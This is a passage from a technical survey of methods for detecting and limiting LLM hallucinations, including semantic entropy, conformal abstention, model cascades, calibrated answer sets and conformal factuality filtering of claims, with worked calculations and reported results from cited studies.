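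In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) propose a way to act on uncertainty without access to the training data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Machine-learning researchers usually use the term for uncertainty about a model's parameters, which more training could reduce. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues would extend it to any uncertainty that can be reduced through available steps such as asking the user to clarify, retrieving a document or changing the prompt. They measure a step's value by how much it is expected to reduce the entropy of the model's answers.

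If a model considers all 365 dates equally likely for a stranger's birthday, the entropy is about 8.5 bits. Finding a birth record could eliminate this uncertainty, but asking the user to rephrase the question wouldn't reduce it. If the model has instead learned the birthdays of two people with the same name and is split evenly between them, the entropy is one bit, and asking which person the user means would eliminate it.

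This is a sensible way to choose between searching, asking and abstaining, but it doesn't guarantee anything about errors. The calculation uses the model's own probabilities, so a search appears to have no benefit when the model confidently repeats a misconception. A document with the wrong date would also reduce the entropy.

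## Answering only when repeated answers agree

A model asked repeatedly for a birthday it hasn't learned will often give a different date each time. A system can therefore sample several answers and decline to respond when they disagree. It must also be able to tell whether two differently worded answers agree.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure disagreement in three steps:

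1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers.

If ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, and the entropy is 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy would be 2.30 nats if all ten answers had different meanings, and 0 if they were identical, even if they were all wrong. This version needs only the text of the answers. Another version weights the answers by their token probabilities and performs about as well.

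The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

The tests covered six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five question sets, on trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and school maths. Semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the entropy of exact wordings and 0.70 for the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was true. A classifier trained on the model's internal state and labelled answers, which semantic entropy doesn't need, reached 0.69 and did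 worse when its training questions came from a different set.

The grouping step can separate compatible answers. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and the model gave a full date in some samples and only the year in others. The year doesn't imply the date, so the method put these answers in separate groups, which made the entropy misleadingly high.

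### Questions with several right answers

Most tests of these methods use questions with one right answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) found that current uncertainty measures work well on such questions but are close to random on ambiguous ones. Its conference version, *Entropy Is Not Enough*, introduced two question sets in which the probability of each answer is known.

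Entropy can be the same for questions with very different error rates. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. It makes no errors if both answers are acceptable, but is wrong half the time if only one is. The entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases, so no entropy cut-off can separate them.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that uncertainty scores rose for every method tested when a question had several valid answers, which made correct answers look more like errors. Scores stayed low on ambiguous questions, however, because the models tended to settle on one reading and answer it confidently.

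Two older results are more favourable. In *MAQA* (2024), entropy remained useful for factual questions with several answers, but less so on reasoning tasks, where models became overconfident after giving their first answer. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) found that an answer's frequency among samples was better calibrated than its likelihood. That study counted an answer as correct if it fitted any reading of the question, which favours a model that picks a reading arbitrarily. A stricter rule lowered the numbers but didn't change the ranking of the methods.

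*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding a signal of ambiguity made uncertainty scores better at predicting errors, whatever the model or dataset. This seems a sensible fix, but training the predictor requires questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear.

### Consistent errors

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that semantic entropy and similar methods measure consistency, not correctness. They compare these methods to clustering algorithms, which can show that points lie close together but not whether they lie in the right place. A model that repeats a false answer gets an excellent score, and users are least likely to notice this kind of error.

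They also show that the methods disagree about which questions are uncertain. For one model and one question set, they listed the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. The lists from semantic entropy and from the model's probability that its own answer was true shared about 15% of their questions, while two random lists would share about 10%. The methods evidently measure different things, but each could still be useful if they catch different errors.

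The usual reply is that consistent answers are still more likely to be correct. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, using eight datasets for question answering, summarising and writing database queries. They sampled 30 outputs per question, five at each of six temperatures, and compared the words in each pair of outputs. On every dataset, correct outputs were more similar to the other outputs for the same question than incorrect outputs were.

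They then used an output's average similarity to the others as its confidence. On the three datasets they tested, this measure had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.85, depending on the dataset and the type of average, compared with 0.62 to 0.75 for the model's average token probability.

Their test may favour consistency somewhat, because for question answering and summaries they also judged correctness by word overlap with a reference. An unusually worded correct answer would look both inconsistent and wrong. The database results avoid this problem, since a query counted as correct only if it returned the right data. But the effect was weaker in a model fine-tuned for writing queries, possibly because its errors varied less. The models are also old, and a larger share of newer models' errors may recur across repeated answers.

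Chen and colleagues answer that a high AUROC can come mostly from easy cases, which is arithmetically correct. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right and answers all of those consistently. Four fifths of its errors are inconsistent, and the rest are as consistent as its correct answers. The AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Yet 6 of every 76 consistent answers, or about 8%, are wrong, and no cut-off on consistency can reduce that share. Chen and colleagues prefer to fix a very low rate of false alarms on correct answers, such as 0.1%, and report the share of errors caught at that rate.

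### From a score to an error limit

An operator can get a guarantee from any score, including one that measures only consistency. The operator chooses a cut-off, lets the system answer only the questions that pass it, and checks those answers on a random sample of questions. The number of errors in the sample gives an upper bound on the error rate. If the score is poor, the system has to decline more questions to stay within a given error limit, perhaps all of them. In the example above, no cut-off would meet a 5% limit, and a large enough sample would show this.

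Suppose the operator fixes the cut-off beforehand, and the system answers 300 of the sampled questions without an error. If the questions are independent and the true error rate among answers is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^300. That is 5% when p is about 1%, so the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. With three errors in 300, the upper limit would be about 2.6%. Only the answered questions need checking, but a system that answers one question in five would need a sample of about 1,500 to produce 300 answers.

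The calculation fails if the operator tries 20 cut-offs on the same questions and keeps the one that looks best, because a bad cut-off may have passed by luck. The simplest correction, also used for a list of prompts, is to divide the allowed chance of failure by the number of cut-offs (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024, *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*). With 20 cut-offs, each limit is allowed a 0.25% chance of failing, and 300 answers without an error give a limit of about 2%. A 1% limit takes about 600 error-free answers. Alternatively, the operator can choose the cut-off on one set of questions and test it on another.

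### Errors among all questions and errors among answers

If a system answers 20% of questions and 25% of those answers are wrong, it makes errors on 5% of all questions. Someone reading an answer needs to know the 25% error rate. A system can also easily meet a limit on errors over all questions by declining to answer most of them. If it answered only 5% of questions and got every one wrong, it would still satisfy a 5% limit.

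Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' conformal abstention method limits the error rate over all questions. It adds one to both the number of wrong answers and the number of calibration questions, then picks the lowest cut-off at which the first number divided by the second is at most the target. This treats the new question as a wrong answer, which is the worst case. With 99 calibration questions and a 10% target, the method allows nine wrong answers.

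This rule needs no correction for trying many cut-offs, because raising the cut-off never adds wrong answers. If the questions are exchangeable, the expected error rate over all questions is at most the target, averaged over calibration sets. The error rate among the answers given can rise with the cut-off, because a higher cut-off can remove a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones.

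Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with Google's Gemini Pro. They generated one answer at temperature zero and ten more at 0.9, then asked the model how many of the ten agreed with the first. They used the probability it assigned to each possible number to compute the expected number of matching answers. On trivia questions, with a 10% target and 800 calibration questions, the system answered 7.1% of all questions wrongly and declined to answer 65.3%, so about 20% of the answers it gave were wrong.

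With a cruder score, which counted matches between pairs of answers, the system declined every question at the same target. No cut-off that let any answers through had met the target, so even the answers with the most agreement must have included too many errors. Chen and colleagues describe this problem, which calibration detected here.

Agreement was most useful for longer answers. With a 5% target and 3,200 calibration questions, the system declined 33% of puzzles about people's schedules when it used the expected count and 61% when it used the answer's log probability. On the trivia questions, which had short answers, the two scores performed similarly, with log probability slightly better at a 10% target and slightly worse at 20%.

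Errors on the puzzles came to 3.5% of all questions, as graded by a language model. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had checked 100 of the model's grades by hand and calculated that, on average, its grading could understate the true error rate by up to five percentage points. The true rate could therefore have exceeded the 5% target.

### Limiting errors among answers

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator choose how often the system should answer, then calculates a lower limit on the share of those answers that are correct. By Bayes' rule, this share equals the fraction of the model's correct answers that pass the cut-off for answering, times the model's overall accuracy, divided by the fraction of all questions that pass. If the model is right on half of all questions, 64% of its correct answers pass and the system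 answers 40% of questions, then 0.64 × 0.5/0.4 = 80% of the answers it gives are correct.

Xu and colleagues bound the two pass rates using the ranks of calibration scores, but they treat the model's accuracy on the calibration questions as its exact overall accuracy. If the model got 50 of 100 calibration questions right, its true accuracy could easily be 42%, and the 80% would fall to about 67%. The formula therefore gives an estimate, not a guarantee, unless the operator replaces the measured accuracy with a cautious lower limit. Counting errors among answered questions, as in the example with 300 answers, is simpler and avoids the problem.

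Their score adjusts the model's token probabilities according to how strongly the layers thought to store facts change the model's internal state. Across six datasets, an average of 75.0% of the answers given were correct, more than with any other score they compared. Computing the score requires access to the model's internals.

Another option is to train a model on labelled answers to judge which ones to release. Chen and colleagues recommend this kind of supervised approach. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained such a selector for Qwen3-14B on 8,000 answers. They compared it with a filter based on the original model's recalibrated probability that its answer was true.

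On trivia questions, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% with the filter to 30.9%, and cut the error rate among answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all questions answered wrongly. That share hardly changed, at about 4.6% with the filter and 4.5% with the selector, so a guarantee about errors over all questions would not have reflected the improvement.

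Terven and colleagues also tested the same selector, without refitting it, on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. Under a scoring rule that penalised wrong answers, it did worse than declining every question would have. A selector can learn from labels to spot wrong answers that a model gives consistently, but what it learns may not carry over to a new source of questions. If it doesn't, the operator needs new checked answers or a method that learns from user feedback when to abstain.

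### Passing questions to a larger model

A system can pass a doubtful question to another model instead of declining to answer. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the question goes to a more expensive model if the first model's confidence is below a cut-off. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an error budget among the models in a cascade.

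The cascade's error budget is a percentage of all questions, so it can be divided among the models. If the cascade accepts one model's answers to 10 of 100 questions and two are wrong, that model has a 20% error rate on its accepted answers but adds only two percentage points to the cascade's error rate. At most one model's answer is accepted for each question, so the models' contributions add up to the total error rate. An operator with a 10% budget could allow the three models 5, 3 and 2 points.

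Sun and colleagues use separate data to build candidate cascades, to select one and to test it. Each model passes if its number of accepted errors plus one, divided by the number of test questions plus one, is no more than its share of the budget. With 318 test questions and a share of 3%, a model can have at most eight accepted errors. They use the cascade only if every model passes. The guarantee needs no correction for the search because the test questions played no part in choosing the cut-offs.

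A cascade built from Llama 3.2 3B, GLM-4 9B and Qwen3-14B made fewer errors than a version with one error limit for the whole system. On MMLU, the error rate fell from 18.0% to 16.7%, and across all three benchmarks the reductions were between 1.3 and 2 percentage points. Each test had only 300 questions, so these differences amount to four to six questions and could easily be chance. The cost saving is clearer, since on MMLU the cascade cost about 41% as much as always using the largest model, though that model had a lower error rate of 11.7%.

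The error budget in these comparisons was 45%, which is too loose to challenge the methods much. On MMLU, the smallest model was wrong on only 25.3% of questions, so a system that always used it would have stayed within the budget. Sun and colleagues chose 45% because both methods passed their tests at that level on all three benchmarks. They note that the guarantee doesn't cover a budget chosen after seeing which budgets pass.

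The guarantee also doesn't cover every answer users receive. If all three models fall below their cut-offs, the system returns the most confident of the three answers, and an error in it doesn't count toward the error limit. In a variant without the formal guarantee, 13.3% of the final answers on MMLU were wrong, but only 9.3% counted as accepted errors. A cascade that accepted nothing would have a counted error rate of zero while still answering every question. An operator can address this by declining such questions, sending them to a person, or counting errors in the fallback answers too.

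## Sets of sampled answers that should contain a correct one

When a model's repeated answers disagree, one of them may still be right. A system can show the user several sampled answers instead of declining to answer, and guarantee that, for 90% of questions, at least one is correct.

Ordinary conformal prediction can't build these sets for open-ended questions. It requires scoring every possible answer, which is easy for a multiple-choice question with four options but impossible for all the strings a model could write. Calibration also requires the score of the correct answer, but an open-ended question may have hundreds of correct wordings, each with a different score.

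In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) calibrate the sampling process instead. They replace the single correct answer with an admission rule, which tests whether a given answer is acceptable. The rule might rely on a comparison with a reference or on a person's judgment.

### Sampling with a calibrated stopping rule

For each prompt, the algorithm starts with an empty set and repeats these steps:

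1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality score is below a first threshold. The score is the model's probability for the answer, adjusted for length.
3. Discard it if its similarity to an answer already in the set is above a second threshold.
4. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if a confidence score for the whole set reaches a third threshold.
5. Stop in any case after 20 samples.

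The confidence score can be the number of answers in the set, the highest quality score among them, or the sum of their quality scores.

To choose the three thresholds, the operator lists many combinations and tests each on calibration prompts. A set fails if it contains no acceptable answer, and the hypothesis under test is that more than 10% of the combination's sets fail. With 100 calibration prompts, if the true failure rate were 10%, the probability of four or fewer failures would be 2.4%, and the probability of five or fewer would be 5.8%. A combination therefore passes at the 5% level if it has at most four failures.

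Dividing the 5% among thousands of combinations would make the test very hard to pass. Quach and colleagues avoid this by using separate data to put the most promising combinations first. They test in that order and stop at the first failure. The first bad combination in the list has at most a 5% chance of passing, and the procedure reaches later ones only if that one passes. The chance that any bad combination passes is therefore at most 5%. Among the combinations that pass, the operator can pick the one with the smallest sets and the fewest wasted samples.

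The resulting guarantee is that, with 95% probability over the draw of the calibration prompts, at least 90% of future sets will contain an acceptable answer. The 90% is an average over all questions, so the rate may be lower for some kinds of question. The user also doesn't learn which answer in the set is acceptable. Quach and colleagues point out that the guarantee requires independent prompts, so it doesn't cover conversations in which each prompt depends on the last.

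They tested the method on trivia questions with LLaMA-13B, news summaries with a 3-billion-parameter T5 model, and chest X-ray reports with a small model built on GPT-2. In each of 100 trials, they used 10% of the data to order the combinations, 20% to test them and 70% to measure the results. For trivia, this meant about 2,900 test questions. The average failure rate never exceeded the target. On trivia, the two confidence scores based on probability gave sets less than half as large as those from taking a fixed number of samples. On the tasks with longer outputs, taking a fixed number gave sets of similar size but wasted more samples than the highest-score rule.

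These results depend on the admission rule. An X-ray report counted as acceptable if an automatic labeller gave it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report. In one published example, the accepted report put scarring in the wrong lung, because the labels don't record the side. That example also allowed 70% of sets to contain no acceptable report. Calibrating with a rule that is too strict is safe, because any answer that passes an exact match would also satisfy a more lenient judge, but a rule that is too lenient doesn't provide this protection.

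*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) cites later work that calibrates stopping rules for reasoning models and agents.

### Answers the model rarely or never gives

Suppose each sample has a 0.2 chance of being correct, independently of the others. After ten samples, the probability that none is correct is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. After twenty, it is about 1%.

More sampling doesn't help with a question whose correct answer the model never produces. If 15% of questions are like this, coverage can't exceed 85%. With a 90% target, the algorithm of Quach and colleagues will then usually find no combination that passes, so it will return no sets.

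An operator can estimate this limit by sampling answers to the calibration questions and calculating the share of questions with no acceptable answer among the samples. Li, Hu and colleagues call this share the minimum risk level in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026). They took 20 samples per question from five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on six datasets. Coverage typically missed the target when the allowed error was below the minimum risk level and met it when the allowed error was above. Extra samples lowered the minimum by progressively smaller amounts.

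*MiRD* (2026) separately bounds how often the samples contain no acceptable answer and how often the filter removes every acceptable answer when there is one. If the first failure happens for at most 10% of questions, and the second for at most 5% of the rest, the total failure rate is at most 10% + 0.9 × 5% = 14.5%. Separate bounds are useful for diagnosis because a better filter can reduce only the second kind of failure.

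The limit can be very low for obscure facts. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) sampled 50 answers per question, ten to each of five rephrasings, from three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. On SimpleQA, the reference answer appeared among the samples for only 21% to 37% of questions, depending on the model. Only two of the 18 combinations of model and dataset could have reached the 90% target. In 16 of the 18, coverage exactly equalled the share of questions whose reference answer appeared among the samples, so the sets left out no correct answer that the model had produced.

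For the weakest model on SimpleQA, the average set contained only 1.7 distinct answers. The model was probably repeating the same few wrong answers, in which case another 50 samples would add little. Using a larger model from the same family didn't help much either, raising the share of questions with a matching answer across all the datasets from 61% with Qwen3-8B to 66% with Qwen3-32B. Leading commercial models also have limits, though these should be higher because the models can recall many more facts.

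Calibrating only on questions whose samples included a correct answer can keep the 90% figure. The guarantee then covers only new questions whose samples also include one, and nobody can identify those without knowing the answers. Azizi trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the samples would include a correct answer. Average coverage was 74% on the questions it selected, compared with 65% overall.

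### Adding "everything else" to the set

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, restore coverage by letting a set include an extra element called "everything else", which stands for every answer the model hasn't produced. A set with all the sampled answers and this element always contains the correct answer. They try to include "everything else" as rarely as possible.

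Their method, CPQ, first decides how many samples to draw for each question. It estimates how much one more sample would reduce the missing mass, the total probability of answers not yet seen. Suppose we have t samples and treat the correct answer as one more draw from the model. An extra sample helps only if it matches the correct answer and none of the t samples did, which makes these two the only ones of the t + 2 draws with that answer. By exchangeability, such a pair is equally likely to occupy any two of the t + 2 positions, so the expected reduction is about 2N/t², where N is the number of answers seen exactly twice.

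If ten samples fall into groups of 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 20%. Two answers have appeared twice, so another sample should reduce that estimate by about 2 × 2/100, or four percentage points. CPQ stops when the expected reduction falls below a cut-off, chosen so that the average number of samples fits the operator's budget. If all ten samples agree, the expected reduction is zero. It is also zero if all ten differ, since another sample would probably be one more new answer. The rule needs a few initial samples, because no answer can have appeared twice after one draw.

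The second step is ordinary conformal calibration. A sampled answer's nonconformity score is one minus its estimated probability. The score of "everything else" is two minus the estimated missing mass, so a set includes it only after all the sampled answers. When the samples for a calibration question don't include the correct answer, the question gets the score of "everything else". If the threshold is 1.7, every set contains all of its sampled answers, and the sets for questions with an estimated missing mass of at least 30% also contain "everything else".

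The rank proof then guarantees any coverage target if the calibration questions have known answers and are exchangeable with new ones. The guarantee holds even if the missing-mass estimates are poor, but poor estimates make the extra element more common. Suppose again that 15% of questions have a correct answer the model never gives. To raise coverage from 85% to 90%, the extra element must cover a third of those questions. A perfect signal would add it to 5% of all sets, whereas a signal unrelated to the failures would have to add it to a third of all sets. The result can be even worse if the model repeats its wrong answers, because the estimated missing mass is then lowest on the questions where the correct answer is absent.

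Noorani and colleagues compared CPQ with the method of Quach and colleagues and a later variant, SCOPE-Gen, after adding the "everything else" element to both. On GSM8K's maths problems, with a 95% target and the same average number of samples, "everything else" appeared in 16% of CPQ's sets, 70% of those from Quach and colleagues' method and 61% of SCOPE-Gen's. CPQ's advantage was much smaller on a harder task, naming shapes from drawing code, where the shares with a 90% target were 76%, 77% and 93% respectively. Each benchmark had only 250 or 300 questions, half of them for calibration.

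Azizi's test was less favourable. Across 29 combinations of model and dataset, CPQ's calibration step added "everything else" for 85% of questions, and coverage reached 99% against a target of 90%. The Good–Turing estimate was barely better than chance at detecting when the correct answer was absent, with an AUROC of 0.55. Ties may explain part of the excess coverage. The estimate is zero whenever no answer appears exactly once, so the calibration step must add "everything else" for all such questions or for none. Azizi's own detector added "everything else" for 46% of questions, with 92% coverage. The two studies may disagree because Azizi used mostly short factual questions, on which small models often repeat a wrong answer.

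### What a user gains from such a set

A set that contains "everything else" can't be wrong, so it isn't by itself evidence that any of the listed answers is right. In practice, returning such a set is like abstaining while suggesting some possible answers. A user could respond by searching for the answer, and a system could pass the question to a larger model.

Coverage counts sets with the extra element as successes, so it overstates how often the other sets contain the correct answer. If coverage is 90% and 76% of sets contain the extra element, the other 24% contribute only 14 points of coverage, which means about 58% of them contain the correct answer. The last column of the table is approximate because it applies this calculation to CPQ's published averages.

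| Task and model | Target | Coverage | Sets with "everything else" | Other sets that contain the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Mixtral 8x7B | 95% | 95% | 16% | 94% |
| Dates, Llama 3 8B | 70% | 71% | 25% | 61% |
| Shapes, Llama 3 8B | 60% | 61% | 7% | 58% |
| Shapes, Llama 3 8B | 90% | 90% | 76% | 58% |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 80% | 79% | 40% | 65% |

On the shapes task, raising the target from 60% to 90% added the extra element to far more sets, but the sets without it were about as unreliable as before. Operators should therefore report coverage with and without the extra element, and how often it appears, as Azizi advises.

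### Calibration without correct answers

*Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the expense of collecting correct answers by calibrating on a model's responses alone. The method turns each response into an embedding and gives the response a high nonconformity score if its embedding points in a different direction from those of the other responses to the same question. The scores from earlier questions set the threshold.

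A 95% target guarantees that the filter discards at most 5% of new responses from the same source on average, whether they are right or wrong. The filter checks how typical a response is, so, like semantic entropy, it misses false answers that a model gives consistently.

No method can guarantee correctness from responses alone. A model could give identical responses on two tasks, all correct in the first and all wrong in the second. The calibration data would be the same, so any method must accept the same responses in both.

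Pang and colleagues tested the filter on four question-answering datasets and two variants. The responses it kept were closer to the reference answers than those it discarded. However, the researchers had mixed in outliers, which are probably easier to filter out than a model's natural errors. On NQ-Open, only 89% of responses passed, against a target of 95%. The researchers attribute this shortfall to small groups of nearly identical responses, although exact ties can only raise coverage.

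Their second method, conformal alignment, uses reference answers during calibration but not afterwards. It looks for a level of strictness at which the worst kept responses are less severely wrong than the worst discarded ones, by a chosen margin. This difference is then guaranteed to appear on a new question with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The kept responses could still all be wrong, as long as the discarded ones were worse.

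The proof requires that if one level of strictness passes, every stricter level passes too. Pang and colleagues' filter can fail this requirement, although they say it meets it. Suppose five responses, from least to most typical, have error severities of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, and we compare the average severity of the worst half of each group. Discarding only the first response gives 1 for the discarded group and 0.25 for the kept group. Discarding the first four gives 0.5 for both, so the difference disappears and the guarantee no longer follows.

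## Removing doubtful claims from long answers

A biography or a medical explanation can contain dozens of claims, and one false claim makes the whole answer wrong. Sampling more answers may not help, because each can contain its own errors. An alternative is to keep one answer and delete the claims most likely to be false. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to do this so that at least a chosen percentage of the shortened answers, such as 90%, contain no false claim.

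Requiring every claim in an answer to be true is a demanding standard. If an answer makes ten claims, and each independently has a 97% chance of being true, all ten will be true only about 74% of the time. To reach 90%, each claim would need about a 99% chance of being true.

### From claim scores to a cut-off

The method, called conformal factuality, works as follows:

1. A language model splits each calibration answer into separate claims.
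2. A scoring rule gives each claim a number, which is higher for claims that seem more likely to be true.
3. People label each claim true or false.
4. For each answer, the operator finds the lowest cut-off above which every claim is true. This is the score of the answer's highest-scoring false claim.
5. The operator sorts these cut-offs and takes the kth smallest, where k is again (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
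6. In a new answer, the system deletes every claim at or below that cut-off, and a language model joins the remaining claims into readable text.

The table works through three short answers with invented scores.

| Answer about | True claims | False claim | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | Won two Nobel Prizes (0.9), born in Warsaw (0.7) | Born in 1869 (0.4) | 0.4 |
| Ada Lovelace | Lord Byron's daughter (0.95), worked with Charles Babbage (0.6) | Died in 1862 (0.8) | 0.8 |
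| Alan Turing | Studied at Cambridge (0.9), born in London (0.5) | Born in 1913 (0.1) | 0.1 |

With a 75% target, k is 4 × 0.75 = 3, so the cut-off is 0.8. If a new answer's claims score 0.9, 0.85, 0.7 and 0.3, the system keeps only the first two. With a 50% target, the cut-off is 0.4 and the system keeps the first three. At the 75% target, the confident error about Lovelace's death therefore causes the system to remove the new answer's third claim, whether or not that claim is true.

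If the four answers are exchangeable, the usual rank proof shows that the new answer's own cut-off has a 75% chance of being among the three smallest, in which case the shortened answer contains no false claims. An answer that had no false claims before shortening will have none at any cut-off. Claims within an answer can depend on each other, because each answer counts as one case.

Mohri and Hashimoto also relate removing claims to conformal answer sets. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" follows from any statement that he was born in a particular place in Kentucky, so it stands for the set of those more specific answers. Removing details from a text enlarges the set it stands for. The text is correct exactly when that set contains the truth, so correctness is equivalent to coverage.

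### The original results

Mohri and Hashimoto tested GPT-4 on 50 biographies, 50 questions that people had typed into Google and 50 competition maths problems. For their best scoring rule, they sampled five more answers to the same question and scored each claim by the number of answers that supported it minus the number that contradicted it. This takes about a dozen extra calls to the model per answer. They labelled the claims themselves, using Google, because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies.

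About a quarter of the original biographies contained no false claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% by removing around half of the claims. On the search questions, it raised the share of correct answers from 78% to 93% by removing about a quarter of the claims. On the maths problems, it raised the share from about 75% to about 90% by removing about 10% of the claims.

In one maths problem, GPT-4 had to add three powers of i and got one wrong. The filter removed that step and left the user a partial solution to finish. A shortened answer can also mislead without containing a false claim. In another example, GPT-4's original answer listed several people called John Estes and included a note that more information was needed. The filtered version described only the blues guitarist, so a reader asking about a different John Estes would not learn that there was more than one.

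The final step, in which a model rewrites the kept claims as continuous text, can also invalidate the guarantee. The proof covers the list, and it applies to the finished text only if the model neither adds nor drops claims. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the list alongside the text.

They also acknowledge that, as usual with conformal prediction, the guarantee is an average over both questions and calibration sets, and that a large change in the questions can invalidate it. When they repeatedly split their 50 cases in half, factuality had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

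### Guarantees within groups

A single cut-off tends to be too lenient for obscure subjects. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for biographies of 8,516 people and grouped the people by their Wikipedia page views. Under the original method, the error rate varied with a page's popularity.

Their method lets the cut-off depend on features of the question. It fits a function to the calibration answers' cut-offs using the pinball loss. For a 90% target, each unit by which the fitted value is too low adds 0.9 to the loss, and each unit by which it is too high adds 0.1. Within a group, the total loss is lowest when 0.9 times the share of cut-offs above the fitted value equals 0.1 times the share below, so 10% lie above it, matching the allowed error rate. Groups can overlap, for example when answers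 are grouped by both topic and source. The fit also includes the new answer, with trial values for its unknown cut-off, to keep it exchangeable with the calibration answers.

In the biography test, this approach held the error rate near its target for every popularity group by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. Results for the least-viewed group are less certain because it contained only 1.5% of the people, or about 88 of the 5,890 calibration biographies. The test allowed up to three false claims per biography because the scores were so poor that a stricter limit would have required deleting most of the text.

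### Lowering the promise to keep the text

On medical questions, the original scoring rule kept only 24% of claims at a 90% target. Cherian and colleagues raised this to 39% by combining four scores and learning the weights that preserved the most claims.

They also let the target vary from question to question. A model fitted on separate data estimates how far the target must fall for the filter to keep at least 70% of an answer's claims, and the system reports the resulting probability to the user. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, the filter removed nearly everything at a 90% target but kept nearly the whole answer at 63%. In their tests, the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the observed rates.

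The reported probabilities are guaranteed to be calibrated within each stated group and range. For example, among answers on one topic with reported probabilities between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% contain no false claim. Reporting a probability is more informative than cutting the answer to a single sentence to meet a fixed target, but it doesn't make the answer more accurate. A patient reading the vaccine answer should still expect a 37% chance that it contains at least one unsupported claim.

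### Adapting to the prompt without named groups

An operator may not know in advance which groups matter. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict each answer's cut-off from its prompt's embedding. They score each claim by its uncertainty, so their filter keeps the claims below the cut-off.

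They then use a second batch of calibration answers to correct the network's predictions. For each answer, they divide the actual cut-off by the predicted one, and they choose a threshold from these ratios. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and the network predicts 0.2 for a question about a landmark and 0.4 for one about an invention. The filter then uses cut-offs of 0.18 and 0.36. Because the network is already fixed, the ratios are exchangeable, and the average guarantee holds even if the network's predictions are poor.

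The tests used 300 texts in each of eight categories, and the target was for 80% of filtered answers to contain no false claims. The table shows the actual percentage in four cases and the average gap from the target across all eight categories.

| Model and category | One cut-off for all | Adapted to the prompt | Separate cut-off per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, inventions | 85.6% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
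| Mistral 7B, landmarks | 73.3% | 79.0% | 80.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, inventions | 86.1% | 80.1% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Mistral 7B, average gap | 3.60 points | 0.87 points | 0.33 points |
| Gemma 3 12B, average gap | 6.45 points | 0.85 points | 0.50 points |

The adaptive method did nearly as well as separate cut-offs, without using the category labels. It also came closer to the target than Cherian and colleagues' method, which used the labels but was slightly too strict. The test probably favoured the adaptive method, because an embedding easily distinguishes a question about a landmark from one about a film. The gaps are averages over 100 random splits of the data. In a single split, a category's result typically differed from its average by five or six points, compared with three or four for the single cut-off.

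The filtered answers were very short. With Mistral 7B, the adaptive method deleted 82.0% of the true claims and kept an average of 3.73 claims per answer, compared with 82.2% and 3.66 for the single cut-off. Adapting to the prompt made the errors more even across categories, but it didn't make the scores much better at separating true claims from false ones.

### Reasoning steps that depend on each other

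Deleting claims one at a time can ruin an argument. If a solution defines a variable in its second step and uses it in its third, removing the second step makes the third impossible to understand, even if it is correct. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a stricter standard, which requires every step in the shortened solution to follow from the question, accepted background facts and the earlier steps that were kept.

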